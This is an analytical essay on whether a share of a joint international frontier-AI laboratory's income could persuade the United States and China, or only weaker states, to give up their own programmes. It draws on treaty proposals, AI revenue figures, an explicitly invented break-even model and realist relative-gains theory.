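# Whether sharing AI's benefits could persuade the leading AI powers, or only weaker states, to give up their own frontier programmes

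## The proposal and the doubt about it

A single international laboratory would be a jointly governed developer, and the only one allowed to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Its member states would ban that work everywhere else, including in private companies and their own agencies, and the laboratory would share with them some of what it earned or made. No such institution exists. Researchers and campaigners have sketched several since 2023, mostly because they fear that developers racing one another will build an AI nobody can control, or that a single government will control one too powerful for anyone else to resist.

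The simplest inducement the laboratory could offer is a dividend, a share of its income. A country that was never going to build frontier AI would give up almost nothing in return. The United States and China would have to close existing programmes, and it is much less clear that any share of income would persuade them to.

### Why the laboratory comes with a ban

A joint laboratory could exist without a ban on AI work outside it. CERN, the European centre for particle physics, cannot stop anybody else from building an accelerator. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue for a ban because a system may improve rapidly during training, which makes a check on the finished model too late. They conclude that somebody must be able to abort the training run, and that this requires one closely watched facility and a moratorium on comparable work elsewhere.

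A joint laboratory might also struggle to compete. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax" by being less capable and less attractive to customers, so a cautious laboratory would lose in an open market. A contributor to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, reckons that a joint laboratory would trail by two or three generations of models unless development paused elsewhere. A laboratory that far behind would probably have little income to share.

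The philosopher Will MacAskill puts more weight on gaining time. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research organisation Forethought, he wants at least a short-term monopoly so that the developer can slow down during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

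A state that signs gives up the right to train models above a certain limit. Most proposals set the limit in compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Hausenloy and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ operations. MacAskill's draft treaty sets it at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, and lets a member exceed it with the laboratory's approval, under oversight to verify that the new model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. The European Union's AI Act applies its category of "systemic risk" to models above 10²⁵, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, so Hausenloy and colleagues' 2023 limit would forbid some models too small to fall into that category.

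To enforce the limit on the size of training runs, governments under MAGIC would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger ones. They would also verify one another's enforcement and stop exports of AI chips to states that stayed out or cheated. A member with its own frontier programme would come to depend on an institution it shares with its rivals for the most advanced AI, a technology with obvious military uses.

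### Three designs

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. In the plan's first phase, according to the short account in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), states license large training runs, prohibit AI that improves itself, require a safety justification for each system, and agree by treaty to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for two decades. GUARD belongs to the next phase, which adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states and rogue developers from undoing those controls. The plan needs the participation of every state that could break the ban, and it calls for a coordinated response rather than one imposed by a single power. The main reason it gives states to join is survival. It starts from the assumption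 that AI could cause human extinction and asks what would solve the problem, so a government that doubts the assumption has much less reason to sign. Income hardly figures in the plan's announcement, though one early reader suggested that GUARD sell stock and subscriptions, as companies do, to win over the industry.

The "AGI" in MAGIC's name stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC along with an initial coalition, and that it might be based somewhere like Singapore, which has strong relations with both. All other countries would get an early and credible promise of membership. The inducement is inclusion itself, which would give countries that a race would leave on the sidelines some influence over the technology and a share of the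 benefits. At first these would be scientific findings such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with another member, and later the profits from general-purpose systems. Security concerns might keep many members out of the laboratory's internal research, but Hausenloy and colleagues think that economic benefits and a safer world would be reason enough to join. They don't offer a comparable explanation of why the champions would take part. They explicitly set aside political feasibility, and imagine the regime growing out of national moratoriums that the United States and a few others impose first. The countries whose consent is hardest to get would therefore have to agree before any laboratory existed to offer them benefits in return.

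MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that set up a global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. His "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries and companies could buy in later. China would be invited to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. The United States would hold a bare majority of the votes, and his argument for why it would join relies heavily on the control it would keep. The others would join because a solo American project would shut them out, at worst to the point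 of "total disempowerment". He calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

MacAskill's plan also has terms for countries that never become members. If they stop training frontier models, they count as "in good standing" and receive a slice of the equity, cheap but restricted use of the laboratory's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that AI will not be used to violate their sovereignty. Countries that keep training lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal models, spy or race. Of the three designs, this one comes closest to paying countries directly for abstaining, but the recipients are countries outside the laboratory. The strongest founder is rewarded mainly with a monopoly that it largely runs.

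### What changes hands

Claire Dennis, who worked on MAGIC, later led a fuller study of what there is to share. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as work that widens other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI, or speeds it up. They sort the options by what the recipient gets:

- Resources are the inputs to AI development: computing power, data, skilled people, and knowledge of how to train a model.
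- Access is the use of finished systems, through applications, through a metered connection to a model on its owner's machines (an API), or through models that anyone may download.
- Money can come as cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global development fund, out of company profits or tax revenue.

Of these ways to share AI's benefits, a dividend paid in money is the least troublesome for a giver that worries about rivals. Computing power can train a new model as easily as it can run a hospital's software, and Dennis and colleagues expect states at the frontier to resist buying chips for other governments for that sort of reason. A model's owner can withdraw API access at any time, which suits the owner but means the user cannot count on keeping it. API access is also worth less to the roughly one third of the world's population without a reliable internet connection.

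Most of this leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, and in the narrower sense that matters for a treaty, only sharing of that kind counts as benefit sharing. Power sharing changes the balance, for example by giving the receiver a vote or veto over what the laboratory builds, unmonitored use of its best models, or offensive military technology. A promise to defend another country can still count as benefit sharing, since the protector keeps its lead. The boundary is blurry because a small amount of computing power is aid, but a large amount would support a frontier programme. Even cash becomes power sharing if the payment is irrevocable and large enough to buy much of what the giver meant to withhold. A state might well insist on power as well as money in return for giving up its own programme, since it would be left with little if the other side reneged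 and revoked the benefits.

### Who has something to give up

How much a state would need to be offered to join depends on what it could do alone. A leading state is one that could plausibly build the most advanced AI itself, which at the end of 2026 means the United States or China. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues named the same two as the main hosts of frontier developers, while noting that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. The two are not equal in every respect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%.

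A middle power has money, talent or a vital part of the chip supply chain, but little chance of leading in AI on its own. The *Blueprint* calls countries of roughly this kind "bridge powers" and argues that it is feasible for a partnership of them to produce frontier models. If that is right, middle powers have something of value to trade when they agree to give up frontier development. A weaker state has no realistic prospect of a frontier programme, so it would be giving up a right it could not have used.

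Each of these states compares the agreement with its outside option, meaning what it can expect if it refuses. A weaker state that refuses would mostly have to buy AI from abroad, on terms set by foreign companies and governments. A leading state can keep racing, and it might come first, come second, or see a disaster wipe out the gains. The outside option also depends on what other states do. A state that refuses to join a shared laboratory faces a very different situation if the laboratory collapses than if it goes ahead with the state's main rival as a member. A treaty can therefore attract states by giving members more or by making refusal worse, as MacAskill's trade ban would. The ban would do the most harm to countries that have to import their AI.

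### The doubt

Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed proposals for AI safety treaties, write that distributing AI resources and technologies could attract states that are not at the forefront of AI development. They also cite a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that such benefit sharing may appeal to states at the forefront that want a larger share of the global market. These suggestions do not settle whether benefit sharing would persuade both groups.

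The market-share argument does not apply, at least to a single laboratory. When Dennis and colleagues discuss market share, they have in mind a leading state that gives benefits to others. It spreads its own companies' products abroad, wins customers in emerging markets before its rival does, and perhaps gains diplomatic support for its export controls. This presupposes that the state has frontier companies. Under a single laboratory, it would close its national programme, the frontier development that its firms and agencies carry on outside any joint body, and would receive a share of the benefits instead of handing them out. Its wish for market share would then be a reason to refuse. Its companies might still have work, since MacAskill would contract the laboratory's development out to firms such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but they could no longer build frontier models of their own.

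Dennis and colleagues come closer to the case of the leading powers when they discuss racing. They argue that sharing could make a race less likely by making it less harmful to lose. But they expect the states behind the frontier to drop out, in return for promises from the states at it. They also imagine a United States so far ahead that it offers competitors limited and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic interests are safe, so the leader is again the one making the offer. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty must include both the United States and China to be effective, and the treaty they recommend makes no exemption for an international laboratory.

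A dividend most easily persuades the states that would give up least by agreeing to the ban. Even if great powers care about money, these proposals offer little reason to think that a dividend would persuade the two states whose programmes it is most important to stop.

None of this rules out an agreement on other grounds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence describes the race as a coordination problem: no state gains from a machine that goes rogue, but states want what AI can do and don't want to fall behind. Critics reply that each state would still do better to defect from a moratorium, even if all of them would be better off keeping it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) answers with a formal model of the payoffs from racing and stopping, in which a moratorium can serve a state's own interest,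 though the room for one currently looks limited. In both arguments, the reason to stop is the danger of AI, not a share of its benefits. Some also doubt that an international organisation is the right means. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks that American politics would be drastically less favourable now to organisations like the original Intelsat, and expects Washington to prefer bilateral deals.

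A government deciding whether to join has to weigh income, rank and security, danger, and control. Income is the easiest to measure, by comparing the dividend with the likely earnings of a national programme. Rank and security concern the state's position against its rivals. An arrangement can make two states richer and still leave one of them second, which may be frightening when the technology has military uses. Danger is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser. Control covers who decides what the laboratory builds and who may use it, and what a member can do if the others break their word. A dividend directly affects only income. That may be most of the decision for a weaker state, which has little rank to lose and was never going to control frontier AI anyway, but a leading state has to weigh the other three as well.

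## The comparison in money alone

A government that cared only about money would join a single laboratory if the dividend and the use of the laboratory's models were together worth more than continuing its own programme. This comparison leaves out rank, danger and control, but it gives a rough idea of how large the dividend would have to be.

### The break-even share

What a national programme is worth depends on whether it wins. Let p be the chance that a state's programme leads, W the value of leading, L the value of following, and C the cost of the programme. The programme is then worth

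N = pW + (1 − p)L − C

A member of the laboratory gets a share s of the laboratory's income M, after the laboratory has paid its own costs. It also gets A, the value to its economy of access to the laboratory's models. Joining is therefore worth

sM + A

The break-even share is the smallest dividend at which joining is worth as much as refusing:

s* = (N − A) / M

Here W and L include private companies' profits and any other gains to the economy from AI, so a dividend of s* would compensate the country as a whole. But the dividend would go to the government, and the owners of an AI company that had to close its frontier work might receive none of it.

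The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose the laboratory's income is 100. On that scale, leading is worth 60, following is worth 15, a national programme costs 5, and access is worth 5. The United States has a 0.7 chance of leading and China has a 0.3 chance.

For the United States, the national programme is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 15 − 5 = 41.5. Subtracting 5 for access gives a break-even share of 36.5%. For China, the programme is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 15 − 5 = 23.5, and the same subtraction gives a break-even share of 18.5%. Together the two would need 55% of the laboratory's income, which leaves 45% to divide among themselves and everyone else, so a bargain exists in money alone.

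If the two governments agree about the odds, the total is 55% whichever country is ahead, because any improvement in one country's chances comes out of the other's. At even odds, for example, each would need 27.5%. But if Washington puts its chance of leading at 0.9 while Beijing puts its own at 0.5, the break-even shares become 45.5% and 27.5%, and the total rises to 73%. If each is certain that it will win, each needs 50%, leaving nothing for anyone else. Some optimism is likely, since a government knows more about its own secret work than about its rival's, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate its prospects while bargaining.

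### Where the surplus comes from

Of the 45 points left over in the example, 25 arise because the laboratory earns 100, whereas a leader and a follower would earn 75 between them. Another 10 come from no longer paying for the two national programmes. The last 10 are the value of access, 5 for each state.

The laboratory might earn more because it would have a wider market. Governments are wary of running their hospitals, banks and ministries on a rival's AI, and a laboratory that both great powers owned could sell to both. It could also charge more because it would have no competitors at the frontier, but that is a more doubtful source of gain. Many of its customers would be firms and households in the member states, so members would pay for part of their own dividends through higher prices. In the formula, M would rise and A would fall. The members would gain as a group only if the laboratory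 sold more than the national programmes would have, or if outsiders paid the higher prices.

Savings on research look more reliable, since two rival programmes run many of the same experiments and a joint one would run them once. How much this saves depends on how ambitious the laboratory is. MacAskill's plan for Forethought has the project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to secure a lead that would let it slow down. Suppose the laboratory in the example costs 5 to run, the same as one national programme. If its costs triple and its sales stay the same, M falls from 100 to 90, and the two leading states need 61% of it. If its costs rise tenfold, M falls to 55 and they need all of it. This calculation is pessimistic, because larger training runs should produce better models and more sales. But a laboratory that spends heavily to secure a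 lead, and then holds back for safety, uses some of the money that might have gone on dividends.

### What frontier AI earns

AI companies' revenue gives some idea of the real sums, and it has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (what they would earn in a year at their recent rate of sales) to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of the year, may be too high.

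Revenue has kept growing since. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion in late November. Together, the two companies, both American, bring in roughly $150 billion a year.

Josh You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, extrapolate this growth. In August the two companies' revenue was about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye don't consider that a reasonable forecast. They argue that either growth slows within those six years or AI reshapes the economy.

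There are some signs that growth is slowing. According to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and then rose by about 45% to $16.8 billion in the third. Williams thinks growth could stay exponential, but also that demand for the company's products might be nearing saturation.

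A wider boom would make both the laboratory and a national programme worth more. Dennis and colleagues think AI will almost certainly raise productivity, but report that economists disagree about how much. Some expect a modest effect, while others think it worth planning for automation extensive enough to drive significant growth within a decade. The evidence so far fits the modest view better. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI's abilities, finds no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

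This disagreement affects the break-even share less than it seems to. If AI turns out to be ten times more valuable, and M, W, L, C and A all rise tenfold, every break-even share stays the same. The shares depend on how much of the total a single leader could capture. You and Bye cite an estimate of almost $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $100 billion, so two leading American companies had around half. That is close to the invented example, where leading is worth 60 and the laboratory 100. But if AI began to speed up AI research, a small lead might grow until the leader took nearly everything. With W at 95 and the other numbers unchanged, the United States would need 61% and China 29%, leaving 10% for the rest of the world.

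The value of following is uncertain for a different reason. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates from five benchmarks that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A country whose models are a year behind can therefore use last year's best AI very cheaply, which is good for its factories and schools, but its AI companies will struggle to earn much by selling it. Following is therefore worth more to a government that mainly wants to use AI than to one that wants to export it. The more following is worth to a government, the larger the dividend it needs to give up its own programme.

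### What it costs

A laboratory could not share out most of that revenue. Anthropic's spending on compute rose to 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*), or nearly $10 billion, and has been quadrupling annually (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). In the first half of the year, the company made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It reported a profit of $1.6 billion, about 10% of revenue, on an adjusted measure that excludes employees' stock and non-cash gifts to charity. If a laboratory took over all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business at a similar margin, it would have perhaps $15 billion a year to distribute to the entire world.

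A dividend is therefore mostly a claim on profits that nobody has made yet. The return on a national programme also depends mostly on future profits, but its owner can decide when to stop investing and start taking profits.

The cost of training is harder to estimate, because the companies' compute bills also cover serving customers. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which looks high given Anthropic's contracts. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, and EconoTimes puts the part due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. That sum covers four years of spending for all purposes, and it is less than half of what MacAskill expects a single run to cost. Anthropic may sign more contracts, however, and if its compute spending kept quadrupling, it would pass $1 trillion a year before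 2030.

These commitments also limit what a state saves by closing its programme. A company barred from training frontier models still has to pay for the data centres it has leased, unless it can cancel the contracts or pass them on. Suppose 3 of the 5 that the United States spends in the invented example are already committed in this way. Joining then saves it only 2, and its break-even share rises from 36.5% to 39.5%. The laboratory could avoid much of this loss by taking over the leases, which would be easier if it hired the same companies to do its work, as MacAskill suggests.

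Sharing future costs might itself attract the United States to an international project. MacAskill thinks it would matter comparatively more if American leaders expected AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they would accept much larger costs for much larger gains. He considers the first outlook more likely, but thinks an international project is less likely under it.

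A government probably knows the cost of its programme better than any other quantity in the formula. It can only guess at its chance of leading and at how much of the market a leader would take, and those guesses have the largest effect on the dividend a leading state needs.

### A state that cannot lead

For a state with no chance of leading, p is zero and the break-even share is (L − C − A) / M. A weaker state has no frontier programme, so C is also zero and "following" means buying AI from abroad. If the laboratory's models are as useful to the state as the ones it would otherwise have bought, L equals A, so its break-even share is zero and it would accept any dividend.

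Its break-even share can even be negative. In the same units as before, foreign AI might be worth 0.08 to an invented small state if it refused and 0.10 if it joined. That state would gain by joining even without a dividend, and would pay up to 0.02 for membership. This depends on the laboratory offering something better than the market does. Dennis and colleagues point out that benefit sharing may be redundant if market forces would spread AI's benefits widely and quickly anyway. Access through the laboratory would then add nothing, and the dividend would be the only inducement to join.

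A state's break-even share is close to zero only if it has a negligible chance of leading and would earn little from following. China in the first example would still need a 5% share even if it had no chance of leading, because a large country with its own AI industry can earn a good deal in second place.

### MacAskill's shares

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" proposes numbers specific enough to test. The United States gets 52% of the equity and the eight other founders share 15%. Non-founding members can buy 23% in stages, and the remaining 10% is reserved for every country in good standing under the ban. Half of that reserve is divided equally among those countries and half in proportion to population.

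The equal half, divided among roughly 195 countries, gives each about 0.026%. China has around 17% of the world's people, so it would get about 0.86% more from the half divided by population size, for a total of nearly 0.9%. Malawi, a poor country of more than 20 million people, would get about 0.04%, mostly from the equal half. The table compares these shares with rounded shares of world output at market exchange rates.

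| | Equity | Share of world output | Equity divided by output share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 26% | 2 |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 18% | 0.8 |
| China, from the reserve | 0.9% | 17% | 0.05 |
| Malawi, from the reserve | 0.04% | 0.01% | about 4 |

Relative to the size of its economy, Malawi does better than the United States and roughly 80 times better than China. If the laboratory's profits one day equalled 1% of today's world output, a little over $1 trillion a year, Malawi would receive between $400 million and $500 million, or about 4% of its current output. China would receive about $10 billion, or about 0.05% of its output. If profits were only $15 billion, which the two American companies might make between them today, Malawi's share would be about $6 million, less than 30 cents a person.

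At 0.9%, the reserve is far below the 18.5% that China needed in the invented example. The exact gap means little, because the 18.5% is made up. But for 0.9% to be enough, the value of China's own programme, beyond the value of access, would have to be less than a hundredth of the laboratory's income, which is hard to believe of a leading state.

The American 52% is well above 36.5%, but the United States would have to pay for it. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and only the reserve is free to those who receive it. If the holders of the other 90% also cover the reserve's share of the costs, the United States would pay nearly 58% of the total, or about $580 billion towards a $1 trillion training run. Its partners and the buyers of the 23% would pay the rest. MacAskill's offer to the United States is better described as a majority stake in a joint business than as compensation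 for closing a programme.

China could also buy a stake as a non-founding member. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives such members the right to buy frontier chips and a share of the profits in proportion to their investment. To reach 18.5%, China would have to buy about three quarters of all the equity on sale, in competition with the European Union, other countries and any company worth more than $1 trillion. The founders could also turn China away, since rejecting an investor takes a two-thirds majority and they hold 67% between them.

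Whether buying equity would leave China better off depends on the price. If the laboratory sold to the highest bidder, buyers would push the price up towards what the shares were expected to earn, and China would do about as well by investing its money elsewhere. Shares sold at cost would be a real inducement if everyone expected the laboratory to be very profitable, and so would a discount. MacAskill suggests Taiwan might get cheaper equity in return for providing chip factories. The founders could in principle offer China a discount in return for stopping its frontier programme, though his plan doesn't include this.

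The plan also makes refusal costly, and in money terms this may do more than the reserve to persuade China to join. If China refuses and the laboratory goes ahead without it, and China's chance of leading falls from 0.3 to 0.1, its break-even share in the example drops from 18.5% to 9.5%. If MacAskill's trade ban also cuts the value of following from 15 to 10, the break-even share falls to 5%. The ban would have to cut that value to 5 for the share to fall to 0.5%, which the reserve could cover. China's home market is so large that losing foreign trade in AI would probably not do that much damage. The laboratory's members would also lose China as a customer and supplier for as long as the ban lasted, which would reduce the income they had to share.

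## Why income may not make up for lost rank

In the invented two-state example, the laboratory earned enough to pay both the United States and China more than they expected from racing, and still had 45% of its income left. Realists, one school of international-relations scholars, would doubt that this brings the two any closer to signing. No authority above states can make them keep their promises, so in the realists' view a government has to worry about how strong it will be if a deal breaks down. It therefore also has to worry about how much its rival gets out of the deal, even if the deal makes both richer.

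### From rank to refusal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that owning advanced chips may come to matter to a state's power as wealth and population once did, because chips can run AI agents that rival a skilled workforce. They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for instance, wreck a rival's infrastructure by cyberattack, but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly" would remove even that fear, perhaps because AI had located the rival's submarines or designed a working missile defence. Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of a few months could be enough to gain one.

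Power of this kind protects a state when promises fail. Money gives some protection too, since a government can spend it on weapons. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem*, a page from an online course, uses this to explain why a state might turn down profitable trade. If the terms favoured its rival enough, the rival could spend its larger profit on an army. But a state can only buy weapons that somebody is able to make. If the decisive ones depend on frontier AI, and only the laboratory is allowed to build it, a member cannot buy them with its dividend.

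The dividend may also stop. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes "Intelsat for AGI" as a plan in which other countries influence a small number of decisions and the United States runs the project day to day. If Washington held back China's share, Beijing could threaten to resume frontier training, but its researchers would have dispersed and the American-run project would have kept working in the meantime. Many bargains survive because each side can answer a broken promise by breaking its own. The political scientist James Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation* (1998) that this can fail when today's deal changes who will be stronger tomorrow, because the injured side may no longer be able to retaliate strongly enough.

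The example gives a rough estimate of how much more income each state would need to accept the risk of being cut off. Suppose each sees a one-in-five chance that, soon after it closes its programme, the others will deny it both the dividend and the models, leaving it with nothing. The United States then needs 46.9% of the laboratory's income, up from 36.5%, and China needs 24.4%, up from 18.5%. Their combined demand rises from 55% to about 71%. If both put the chance above 41%, no division of the income satisfies them. A larger dividend can offset the risk in theory, but it also gives the others more to gain by keeping the money.

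*AI Sovereignty* (2026) models AI as an instrument of national power and predicts that states without their own AI will risk strategic disadvantage and accept the hazards of relying on a foreign supply chain. A leading state that agreed to give up its frontier programme would be choosing to take on these risks.

### Relative gains

Joseph Grieco (1988) gave the realist worry its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. He was arguing with scholars who accepted that nobody can enforce agreements between states, but thought international institutions could help states cooperate anyway. Those scholars mostly assumed that a state cares about its absolute gains, meaning what it gets for itself. Grieco thought it also cares about relative gains, meaning what it gets compared with what its rival gets. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes Grieco's claim that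 a state's fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Grieco expected such a state to turn down, leave or limit a deal that gave its partners more than it got, even if its own gain was large.

Concern for competitiveness already affects AI diplomacy. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the G7 countries made their reports on the risks of advanced models voluntary so that none would limit its own competitiveness.

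Grieco put the idea in a formula:

U = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain)

Here k measures how much the gap matters to the state. Grieco held that it is above zero even between allies. A simpler version is easier to apply to the laboratory:

U = own gain − k × rival's gain

The two formulas rank deals in the same way once k is rescaled, so that a k of 1 in Grieco's version becomes 0.5 in the simpler one. In the simpler formula, a state with a k of 0 cares only about its own gain, while a state with a k of 1 would pay a dollar to deny its rival a dollar.

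Lieshout found that Grieco's formula does not always match Grieco's verbal argument. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5. The result is positive, so the state should join the deal, but Grieco's argument implies that it should refuse. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what a state could expect without the deal. A government might join an alliance even though it hates how much its ally gains, because the alternative is destruction. The same correction applies to the laboratory, so "gain" here means whatever a state gets beyond the value of its national programme.

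The table shows which divisions both states would accept if they shared the laboratory's entire income of 100 between them and agreed about the odds of winning a race.

| k | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5 to 81.5 | 18.5 to 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 51.5 to 66.5 | 33.5 to 48.5 |
| 0.8 | 56.5 to 61.5 | 38.5 to 43.5 |
| 1 | 59 | 41 |

At a k of 1, neither state accepts a smaller gain than the other's, so their gains must be equal. Only one split achieves this, and it puts the United States 18 points ahead, the difference between the values of the two national programmes (41.5 and 23.5). If other countries took 20 of the income, the split would be 49 to 31. If the laboratory's income doubled and the national programmes kept their value, it would be 109 to 91. The gap is always 18, and the extra money makes neither government keener to join because its rival gains the same amount. If k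 is above 1, no deal that benefits both states is acceptable to both.

Disagreement about the odds makes a bargain much harder to reach. When Washington put its chance of leading at 0.9 and Beijing put its own at 0.5, a bargain in money alone was still possible. With the same estimates and a k of 1, Washington would insist on being 36 points ahead, while Beijing, which thinks the two are equal, would not accept being behind at all. The bargain disappears once k passes about 0.43, so a moderate concern for rank, together with some optimism, is enough to prevent it.

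Caution could instead favour a deal. The 18-point lead is an average of two outcomes: the United States has a 0.7 chance of finishing 45 points ahead and a 0.3 chance of finishing 45 behind. A cautious American government might prefer a certain lead of 18. China would accept certain second place to escape a probable and larger defeat. Whether that appeals to Beijing depends on how much it values its 0.3 chance of coming first.

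Up to a k of 1, then, two states that agree about the odds can always find a split that works, so it is puzzling that relative gains should block a deal at all. Fearon answers that they do so only when states can neither commit themselves not to use a stronger position to extract more later nor divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. He complains that realists never explained when states would be unable to divide the gains in this way. Grieco responded that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it was implausible to suppose they would routinely solve the problem by bargaining.

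Closing the national programmes would change each state's military prospects as well as its income, and military prospects are much harder to divide. If only income were at stake, a split of 59 to 41 could solve the problem. Fearon notes in a passage about civil wars that state power can become effectively indivisible, because the faction that gets it can use it to eliminate the other. The laboratory's best model may be similar, because the state whose soldiers guard the data centre could seize it, and 18 points of income would not undo that. Fearon also expects states to bargain harder over lasting arrangements, since they will have to live with the terms for longer, so an argument about those 18 points could hold up a permanent laboratory for years.

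### Two rivals or many

The most hopeful reply to Grieco is Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), which found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more than two competitors.

Suppose, for example, that a state compares itself with the average of its rivals, and k is 1. If it has one rival, and a deal between them gives each 10, the deal is worth nothing to it. If it has ten rivals and makes the same deal with one of them, while the other nine get nothing, the average rival gains 1 and the deal is worth 9. The two partners pull ahead of the other nine, and a state that refuses such deals falls behind those that accept them.

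Snidal found that even between two states, relative gains matter much less if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Grieco objected in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal replied with another proof that the effect of relative gains weakens as the number of states increases, this time without the disputed assumptions.

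Even if Snidal is right, his result gives little reason for optimism about the United States and China, because frontier AI at the end of 2026 is close to his two-state case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes only two players because computing power and talent are so concentrated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, likewise starts with the United States and China as the only members of its governing council. Neither country worries much about whether Brazil or France gains from the laboratory. If the laboratory admits and pays every state, its members also have no outsiders to pull ahead of.

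*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) draws on older work by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane to argue that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and notes that a pause between two leading AI powers would have both features. But a deal between two lacks a source of pressure present in talks among many states, where, Fearon observes, any state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany could credibly threaten to form a free-trade area of their own. Such a threat has little force against a state whose participation the agreement requires.

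### Whether force is a live option

Grieco thought the lack of a world government inherently makes states worry about relative gains. But that lack is constant, while the worry seems to vary. The United States, for example, worries far more about Chinese chips than about Dutch ones. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the difference to the constraints states face. In his model, states want only to do well for themselves. If fighting would do little enough harm to be worth considering, a rival could use its larger gain to win a later war, so states refuse unequal deals. If fighting would do too much harm, a rival's extra wealth is no threat, and states accept such deals. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, concludes from this that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. In terms of the formula,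 k itself has to be explained, and it depends on how usable force is. Grieco called Powell's model constructive, but thought it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains.

A war between the United States and China would be ruinous because both have nuclear weapons, so Powell's model suggests that k should be low. Their enormous trade fits that prediction, but American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China do not, because they cost American companies sales in order to slow a rival.

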